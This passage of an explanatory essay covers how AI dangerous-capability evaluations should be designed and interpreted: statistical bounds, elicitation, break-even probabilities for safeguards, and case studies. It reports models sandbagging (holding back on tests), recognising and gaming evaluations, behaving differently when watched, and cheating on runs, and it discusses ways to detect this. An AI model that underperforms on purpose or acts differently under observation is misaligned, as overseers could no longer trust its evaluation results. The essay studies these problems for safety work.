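| Failures, with no success | Highest success rate still open | Chance of a success in 20 further tries at that rate |
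|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten runs at its simulated network attack. If the model had failed all ten, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would still have been about 26%, which is high enough to be useful to almost any attacker willing to keep trying. A model with exactly that success rate would fail all ten runs about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 5% chance of being above 26%. To estimate the probability that the model is capable, a reviewer also needs a prior.

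A single run is especially weak evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated tests of how often AI agents did irreversible damage on 20 tasks. The most capable model in the study did damage on only one task, and a single run of that task would miss it 84% of the time. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The study measured damage rather than skill, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

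### What the bound assumes

Three hundred runs can provide far fewer than 300 independent observations. Suppose the testers run the model 15 times on each of 20 networks, and its success depends almost entirely on the network. They then have about 20 independent observations, and the limit is 14% of networks instead of 1%. A broken tool or a misleading instruction in the set-up can also make all the runs fail together.

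The bound also covers only tasks like the ones in the test. To apply it to real firms, the testers would have to draw their test networks at random from the networks that matter. But an attacker doesn't choose at random. He looks for the target and the wording of the request that give the model the best chance of success. The model could succeed less than 1% of the time on average and still succeed nearly every time in a small group of cases.

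*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves that the testing required depends on the kind of claim. If the claim is about average performance over a known population of tasks, testing a random sample of them is enough, whatever the model is like inside. If the claim covers several environments with nothing in common, such as very different kinds of firm, each environment needs roughly as many tests as it would alone. When environments overlap, the total is smaller.

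A claim that there are no exceptions at all is much harder to support. The proof compares a model that has no exceptions with one whose exceptions form a small block somewhere among all the possible inputs. If 1,000 out of a trillion possible inputs would bring out a dangerous ability, a million tests have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting any of them. If the tests all miss, the two models give identical results.

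The theorem is about simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks, but they don't prove it. The theorem also describes a worst case. Some families of functions are easier to test because any function that is wrong at all is wrong on exactly half of its inputs, so a few random tests will expose the error. It is not known whether real models have any helpful structure of this kind, and a developer who assumes they do should say so.

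Some published claims of absence fall short of even the simpler statistical standard. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, also at ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a test in which a policy sets the success rate that would matter and testers must show that the model's true rate is lower. When they applied this test to published data, several widely cited findings of absence had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

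They also propose a sequential test, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops once it is decisive. When the model lacks the capability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. No stopping rule can rule out a 1% success rate in fewer than 299 trials, because a model with exactly that rate has more than a 5% chance of failing every trial in a shorter run. The saving therefore applies to larger tests that tolerate an occasional success. These are often worth running, because a model with a true rate of only 0.1% would still succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and a test that allows no successes could not then rule out a 1% rate.

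A developer that makes many claims that a model lacks a capability needs more trials for each claim. If each of ten claims has a 5% risk of error and the errors are independent, the risk of at least one error is about 40%. The simplest correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include among their tools, divides the 5% by ten. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 trials for each capability.

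Trials of human uplift have a similar problem. Suppose 2 of 20 people complete a laboratory task without a model's help and 4 of 20 complete it with help. The difference is not statistically significant, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 33. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be a safety concern, and recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. If they find no significant effect, they should run an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the data show that any effect lies within limits set beforehand.

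Running many prompts is also a poor way to look for very rare behavior. Kaur considers a model that never produces harm on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. The likelihood ratio between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate half as high is 0.77, so the result should hardly change a reviewer's mind about which rate is right.

A single campaign by skilled testers could provide much stronger evidence. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unacceptably risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. These rates are invented. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, which may have an interest in skilled testing, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that interest. It shows why the effort behind each attempt can matter more than the number of attempts.

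### Too little elicitation

A confidence interval describes the model in the set-up that the testers gave it. Running the test more times narrows the interval, but a better set-up can still produce a result far outside it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of hacking skills. The model at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then ran the same model with better supporting software, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several attempts.

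Barnett and Thiergart thought that models later than GPT-4 Turbo, trained to use tools, might need less help from a harness. But the choice of harness alone still changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have attributed it to a limit in the model.

The low feasibility scores in the biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 raise the same doubt. The system card passages that thezvi quotes describe significant operational problems, which came at least partly from the product and its tools rather than the model's abilities. They also describe faults that look like the model's own, such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation. Better tools might have raised the scores, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Most participants said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model, so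 the low scores don't show that it was no help.

Refusals can hide ability too. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harm in its answers, because none of the three determines the others. A harm score covers only the answers a model gives, so a model that knows a great deal but refuses nearly every request can score low until someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals. Testers can largely avoid this problem if they have access to a helpful-only version of the model, which rarely refuses.

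How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the overseer is worried about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the testers with the attackers they stand in for. If a hundred full-time contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone terrorist probably can't either, since the contractors have greater numbers and each is likely to be more skilled. Their failure is weaker evidence about what an intelligence agency could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of argument about misuse in principle, but add that testers need an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Testers lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the developer publishes them.

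A model's failure on a test also becomes outdated, because people keep finding better prompts and tools for it. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result.

### When a model does not do its best

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The testers have been thorough, so a model with the ability would fail the test only 5% of the time, while a model without it would always fail. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability and 15 of those would fail, as would all 700 without it. So 15 of the 715 failures would come from models with the ability, and if the model fails, the reviewer's probability falls from 30% to 2.1%.

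If each capable model also has a 20% chance of holding back throughout the test, 60 of the 300 capable models hold back and fail. Another 12, which is 5% of the remaining 240, fail by bad luck. Capable models then make up 72 of the 772 failures, or 9.3%. More trials could catch the 12 unlucky models, but the 60 that hold back would still fail, so the probability that a failing model is capable can't drop below 60 out of 760, or 7.9%.

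In general, if the prior probability of the ability is π and the chance that a capable model holds back is h, the floor is

πh / (πh + 1 − π)

The same formula applies to anything that would make every trial fail. If there is a 20% chance that a faulty tool made success impossible, the floor is 7.9% for that reason alone. Once there are enough trials to make bad luck an unlikely explanation, running more wastes money, and the testers should look for causes of failure that all the trials share.

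A model can score below its ability for several reasons. Its training may have made it tend to avoid anything that looks harmful, or it may misunderstand what the testers want. Researchers have also shown in experiments that models can underperform on purpose.

Nobody has measured how often any of this lowers the scores of current models on capability tests. There is much more evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic described the rate in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model doesn't always say when it recognizes a test. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like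 US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to near the American level in a few months.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no idea of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader knows that the results may be off but can't correct for it.

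Models can do worse in a test than in real work, which is the opposite of what people expect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. The study compared the models' behavior in a test with their behavior in similar real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

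The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test runs to real sessions only roughly and that six models are a small sample. They also studied conduct rather than skill, but the same kind of mistake could lower a capability score even when a model has no intention of hiding anything. For example, a model may well refuse a hacking task if it thinks the task is testing whether it will refuse.

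A quick outside experiment suggests that the newest models may be more sensitive to cues that they are being tested. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one cue. But anyone who used the 7% figure to judge how well Fable 5.2 can find such shortcuts would badly underestimate it.

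None of these figures can replace the invented 20% in the calculation. They come mainly from tests of conduct, and a model that recognises a test may still work hard at it, as students do in exams. But given these figures, a developer can no longer assume that its model didn't notice the test, and needs some other reason to think the model did its best.

### The case that tests give only lower bounds

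Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing when they have got its best performance. A model might also be partly competent at each component of a dangerous task and pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for harm that a model does on its own than for misuse, because a model acting alone might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

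The claim that success "conclusively establishes" a capability is a little too strong, since a model can also complete a test by cheating or because it has seen the answers. Success is still better evidence of a capability than failure is of its absence, because a reviewer can often check a success by reading the transcript or changing the questions, while a failure may leave nothing to check.

In the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) tries to prove a version of the thesis by looking at the examiner instead of the model. An examiner might send a model worked solutions, ask it to send each one back, and check only the final answer. A model that reads the reasoning can return exactly the same replies as a model that reads only the answer, so the examiner can't detect the extra ability. But a model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to two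 solutions that need different ones, so it must get one of them wrong.

A pass therefore shows that the model can make every distinction the judge makes, but not whether it can make more. Harder problems don't change this, but a judge who also read the reasoning could establish more. Even then, no judge who sees only behaviour could tell a weak model from a perfect imitation of one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mahran concludes that when a safety case uses behaviour alone to show that the model lacks an ability, it must include the assumption that the model cooperated.

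The proof has demanding assumptions. Unless the judge tests every relevant input, which is impossible in practice, a pass doesn't guarantee that the model can make the distinctions the judge makes. The theory doesn't allow for partial ability to tell two inputs apart, or for models that remember earlier questions. It shows that a perfect imitation could exist, but not that any real model would attempt one or could work out how. It also applies only to a fixed model, so it doesn't cover tests that retrain the model first.

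An overseer can often act on a probability, even though the thesis is about what tests can prove. In the earlier calculation, failure lowered the reviewer's estimate that the model was capable from 30% to 9.3%, despite a 20% chance that a capable model would hold back. If the developer can justify putting that chance at 2%, the floor on that estimate drops from 7.9% to below 1%. So claiming that a model lacks a capability requires evidence about whether it tried, as well as a low score.

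### Evidence that can support a claim of absence

Testers can train a model on the task that it failed. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) gives the example of testers who randomly split a set of questions about biological weapons, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. Because the training penalises wrong answers, a model could keep failing deliberately only by interfering with its own training. Hubinger thinks this would be so difficult that such tests will probably stay trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. A test without this training is trustworthy only if the model isn't trying to game it. If nobody can write correct answers to train on, testers can reward the model's own successes, but this doesn't work if the model never succeeds.

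Experiments give this reply some support. Mahran discusses work in which researchers deliberately locked abilities away in test models. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) often recovered the abilities by training the models on a few good examples. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but that in one type of model only further training recovered the ability to write code. Suppose training would restore the ability in three-quarters of the cases in which a capable model holds back. A failure after training would then lower the floor in the earlier calculation from 7.9% to 2.1%.

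Training can still fail for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research points out that a model may do worse imitating human demonstrations than using its own methods. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't write examples of a skill that no human has, such as finding an undiscovered kind of security flaw.

Evidence from inside a model can help where behaviour is ambiguous. In another experiment that Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Models working at their true level got steadily worse, while some that were underperforming got better, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. Anthropic tried a more targeted change, suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested. According to a company passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned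 behaviour and had limited effects on other evaluations.

A developer could also suppress a model's awareness of being tested during a capability test. If the score stayed low, that would be some evidence that this awareness wasn't the cause. But the suppression has to work, and thezvi notes that in Opus 4.6 it reduced the awareness the model put into words but had little effect on awareness it didn't express. Mahran similarly warns that if a tool for reading a model's internal states can't distinguish two states, finding no difference with it doesn't show that they are the same.

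Comparisons with other models and other skills take less work. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a score fits the trend from earlier models, and whether the model finds hard problems harder than easy ones, as models usually do. A model that beats its predecessor at everything except one dangerous skill deserves a closer look. A model that held back on every skill would be less conspicuous, but it would also be working against engineers trying to improve its general performance. Trends are a weaker check on abilities that appear unpredictably, and they can't reveal a fault that has lowered every generation's scores in the same way.

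Redwood's post also argued that models of its time could barely think of underperforming as a strategy. The 2026 evidence of evaluation awareness makes it unwise to rely on that now.

Use after release provides another kind of evidence. Many people try things that the testers never thought of, and some of them have both skill and a strong motive. Models also seem less likely to take real use for a test, since Infobae reports that they did so in 5% to 24% of real sessions. If months pass and nobody gets a model to do something, that is some evidence that it can't. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a success would have become known, and a criminal who succeeds has reason to keep quiet. Filters on the public version also stop most users from finding out what the model can do without them. This evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

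A developer can strengthen any of this evidence by testing for easier tasks than the one it fears. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes how to do this for hacking risks. The developer lists who might attack what, and how, then picks the easiest of these attacks, builds test tasks that stand in for them, and explains why its elicitation was good enough. If a model can't manage the easiest harmful attack, it very probably can't manage the harder ones either. Failure by a wide margin also leaves room for error in the elicitation, because better prompts or tools would have to improve the model's performance enormously to change the conclusion.

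As models improve, the margin between their results and the threshold shrinks. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an argument from low scores should fall as results approach the threshold, because small doubts about the test tasks, the threshold itself or the model's effort could then change the conclusion. Claude Mythos 5.2 may be nearing that point on novel biological weapons. thezvi isn't convinced that expert exercises like Anthropic's would give advance warning of the model that crosses the threshold.

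## When should a result change a decision?

In the earlier example, a reviewer's estimate of the chance that a model had a dangerous ability fell from 30% to 2.1% after the model failed a thorough test. Whether the developer can release the model without extra safeguards depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. People may get hurt if the developer leaves the safeguards off a dangerous model, while honest users lose useful help if it applies them to a harmless one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that people may lose trust in an evaluation that is too strict, which matters when a real risk appears later.

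### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of applying safeguards, including the cost to users, and L the loss that the safeguards would prevent if the model has the capability. Assume for now that they would prevent the whole loss, and that a model without the capability does no harm. Applying the safeguards then costs C whatever the model can do. Leaving them off costs L if the model has the capability and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it has the capability, the expected cost of leaving them off is pL, so the developer should apply safeguards when

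pL > C

p > C/L

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of C to L, so the units don't matter. With C = 5 and L = 100, it is 5%. The reviewer's 2.1% is below that, so the developer can leave the safeguards off. If L were 1,000, the break-even probability would be 0.5%, and the developer would keep the safeguards on given the same test result. Two committees that agree on what the test showed can therefore be right to make different decisions if they face different losses.

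The rule follows from choosing the act with the greater expected value, which Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. To compare two acts, we take the difference in value between them under each hypothesis, multiply it by our degree of belief in that hypothesis, and add up the results. Applying safeguards is better by L − C if the model is capable and worse by C if it isn't. The sum p(L − C) − (1 − p)C simplifies to pL − C, which is positive exactly when pL > C.

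Nobody knows the exact loss, L, from something like a cyberattack or an epidemic, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the probability is 30% and safeguards cost 5, they are worth applying whenever L is above about 17.

If safeguards cost C and would prevent only a fraction r of a loss L, the break-even probability of that loss rises from C/L to C/(rL). Halving the safeguards' effectiveness doubles the probability needed to justify their cost. The risk remains even when poor safeguards aren't worth their cost, so a developer should also compare other options, such as releasing the model to fewer people or not at all.

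### What a test is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. Without a test, the reviewer's committee would apply safeguards because 30% is well above 5%, and its loss would be 5.

Now suppose the committee can use the thorough test, which capable models fail 5% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 285 are capable and succeed, so they get safeguards at a total cost of 1,425. Another 15 are capable but fail, and they cause losses of 1,500. The 700 harmless models all fail and cost nothing. The average cost per model falls from 5 to 2.9, so the committee should pay at most about 2.1 per model for the test. Even a perfect test would be worth only 3.5.

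If there is a 20% chance that a capable model holds back, the thorough test has a 24% miss rate. The probability that the model is capable is then still 9.3% after it fails the test. That is above 5%, so the committee should apply safeguards whether the model succeeds or fails. The test is informative, since failure cuts the reviewer's estimate by more than two-thirds, but it has no value for this decision because no result could change it. A committee that skipped safeguards when the model failed would do worse than one that ignored the test.

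| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never apply safeguards | 30 |
| Always apply safeguards | 5 |
| Apply them only if the model succeeds on the test with a 5% miss rate | 2.9 |
| Apply them only if the model succeeds on the test with a 24% miss rate | 8.3 |

For a prior probability π, a failure can change the decision only if the miss rate is below

(C / (L − C)) × ((1 − π) / π)

which is about 12% in this example. If there is a 20% chance that a capable model would hold back, only a different kind of test, such as one that first trains the model on the task, could get the miss rate that low. A developer can therefore work out before testing whether a planned test could make any difference, and spend its money on a better one if not.

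The test with a 24% miss rate might still be useful to an overseer whose safeguards cost 10 instead of 5. The break-even probability would then be 10%, and a failure by the model would be just enough to justify leaving the safeguards off. Using two such tests might also help. If the model failed both, and the misses were independent, the probability that it has the capability would fall to 2.4%. But a model that holds back on one test may well hold back on the other, in which case the second failure adds little evidence.

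### Results that nobody acts on

Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information is formally valueless if it doesn't change what anyone does. He concludes that evaluations need a framework, in company policy or in law, that settles what firms must do with the results. He also warns that the value of information can be messy in complex environments. Each test needs a role in some decision, but that decision can be small, so it would be a mistake to drop every test that doesn't decide a release. *From More to Better* (2026) describes a debugging test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether the weakness should also block a launch depends on how often users meet it and how much harm it does. A rare but damaging failure might block a launch even if average quality had improved.

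Someone must also be free to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployment in which the firm received findings every two weeks for five months but changed the production system only three times. This suggests the firm lacked capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information, although a policy of bundling changes together would produce the same pattern. More frequent testing probably wouldn't have helped this firm much.

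Evaluators can also go too far the other way and choose tests for their effect on decision-makers. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, advises evaluators to test capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act and that existing tools such as export controls could address. He accepts that these might not be the most concerning capabilities in isolation. This is sensible advice for getting busy officials to read a report. But a vivid demonstration can persuade a legislature to act without changing the probability of harm much, and such a result doesn't justify the change in policy.

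### Cheap tests first

Regulators also have to weigh the cost of the tests. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with cheap tests that are informative when a model fails them. Its example is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the segments of code that contain planted security flaws. A model that can't exploit a flaw when shown where to look is unlikely to find one unaided. Success is much less informative, so the regulator could then require a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

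The break-even rule shows why this can work. Suppose an easy test has a miss rate of only 2%, but half of all harmless models also succeed on it. With the same prior and costs as before, a failure lowers the probability to 1.7%, low enough to leave the safeguards off. A success raises it to only 46%. Even with many false alarms and no second test, the expected cost falls from 5 to 3.8.

Mougan and colleagues judge a test by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test could meet all four criteria even if no result would change a particular decision, so a regulator should check separately whether any result would.

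A very cautious overseer might instead use the minimax criterion and choose the policy with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. Always applying safeguards costs 5 whatever the model can do. Relying on the test with a 5% miss rate costs 9.75 on average if the model is capable. Minimax therefore keeps the safeguards on, as it would for any test that sometimes misses. Such an overseer has no use for the test in this decision and should tell the developer so before the developer pays for one. Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic as a general rule, but he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when. Mougan and colleagues read the EU's precautionary principle less drastically, as a strong reason to keep testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

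### Who should weigh the costs?

Someone has to supply C and L, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether that is part of a scientist's job. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

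Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The harm from a mistake depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify the use. A standard of proof low enough for monkeys would endanger children, while one high enough for children would lead the vet to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey's view was that the scientist should report a single probability that the batch is safe, which the doctor and the vet can each weigh against the harm a mistake would do to their own patients.

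Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that this was a serious difficulty for his view, which also lacked a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

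Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Douglas argues that scientists also take this risk when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat livers twice, and each evaluation produced a different tumour count. In 1990, a group of seven pathologists resorted to majority votes. If a pathologist counts doubtful cases as harmless, regulators may protect the public too little, and if she counts them as cancer, industry may face needless costs. Pathologists make these choices before an official sees the tumour rate,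 and he can't weigh risks he doesn't know about. Douglas still holds that wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it, and that values come in only when the evidence leaves room for error.

Douglas also thinks that Jeffrey overlooks the authority of scientists, whose statements other people tend to act on. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

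### Verdicts or probabilities

Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice between issuing a verdict, such as "this model can't break into a firm's network", and reporting the probability that it can. Jeffrey's argument is strong here because the same result may reach a developer, a regulator and an insurer, for whom mistakes have quite different consequences. If the probability is 9.3%, a verdict that the model is safe suits an overseer whose break-even probability is 10% but misleads one whose break-even probability is 5%.

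The decision also depends on who bears the costs. A developer bears much of the cost of safeguards, through lost sales and delays, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Suppose the developer would bear the full safeguard cost of 5 but only 10 of the 100 lost in an attack. Its break-even probability is then 50%, while society's is 5%. At a probability of 30%, a developer that was honest about the evidence but counted only its own costs would leave the safeguards off, which would be the wrong decision for everyone else.

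But Douglas is right that a probability can also contain hidden judgements. Choosing how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs was much like deciding what to do with a doubtful slide. METR published an estimate for each option, so readers could see how much the choice changed the result. If METR had picked one option and converted its estimate into a probability, it would have made that choice for readers.

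An evaluation involves hundreds of judgements of this kind, so nobody can publish them all. Evaluators can instead report how strongly the result supports the claim, preferably as a likelihood ratio so that overseers can use their own priors, and list the choices that could move the probability across a plausible break-even point. A range for the probability is better than false precision and is often enough to make a decision. If the probability is between 10% and 40% and the break-even figure is 5%, the overseer can apply safeguards without a more precise estimate.

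Verdicts still make sense when someone with authority has already set the standard. If a regulator asks whether the probability is above 5%, an evaluator can answer yes or no using the regulator's values instead of their own.

### A trial with biology novices

A randomised trial from 2025 shows how hard it can be to turn a result into a decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

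The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Model users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also got further at 21 of the 22 protocol steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

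Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran an additional analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access probably helped, but only modestly, and a threefold increase on a typical task is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is slightly weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

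The main comparison is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a reviewer thought it 30% likely that the models double a novice's odds, and otherwise expected no effect. The trial would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if the models double the odds and about 95% of the time if they have no effect, so a non-significant result lowers her estimate only to about 22%. That is still well above the break-even probability of 5%, so the result is no reason to remove safeguards.

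The pooled estimate is more useful, but how useful depends on the harm an overseer has in mind. It gives some reassurance to an overseer who would act only if success tripled, but almost none to one who would act on a 50% increase, since a ratio of 1.5 is close to the middle of the interval.

The trial leaves the main question open for newer models. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for roughly the last two weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and later tools with specialised biological training make fewer such errors. Novices may also get better at using models, and 40% of those in the trial never uploaded an image to one. The models had no safety classifiers, so classifiers don't explain the small effect. Hong and colleagues still warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

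Part of the finding may well apply to newer models. The models in the trial scored well on biology benchmarks but didn't give their users a large advantage in the laboratory, where people need manual skill and have to recognise when an answer is wrong. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a 2026 model would help a novice much. But a reviewer can't assume that the help is still as modest as it was in 2025.

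### "Cannot rule out"

A developer can act before it has settled what a model can do, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI based the announcement on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

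At this stage, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to treat Astra as below the threshold. The break-even rule supports this arrangement if the controls are a small burden (a low C) compared with the harm they might prevent (a high L), because even a small probability of that harm is then enough to justify them. OpenAI could lift a pause within weeks if the model turned out to be less capable, but nobody could undo a serious attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gave the company a reason to act before a release decision, since it requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, while for the High level it concerns deployment.

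On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, this time citing positive evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the problems had leaked into training, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

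OpenAI's own policy then required it to show that its safeguards were good enough. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that other protections would back up these refusals. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people who defend networks.

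OpenAI therefore had the burden of proof and also decided whether it had met that burden. Its August wording makes the decision hard for anyone else to check. "Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%, and OpenAI gave no probability for Astra and no threshold below which it would rule the capability out. A government that considered a cyberattack more harmful than OpenAI did could agree that the August controls were justified and still not know whether they were strict enough.

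## Can a conclusion be right when the evidence offered does not support it?

A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is weak, because other evidence may support it. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger that its models would automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

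The assessment is part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic worries that AI able to do nearly all research work could speed up technological progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and that such AI could do unlimited harm if it also had dangerous goals. To assess this risk, Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

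### Why Anthropic asked its staff

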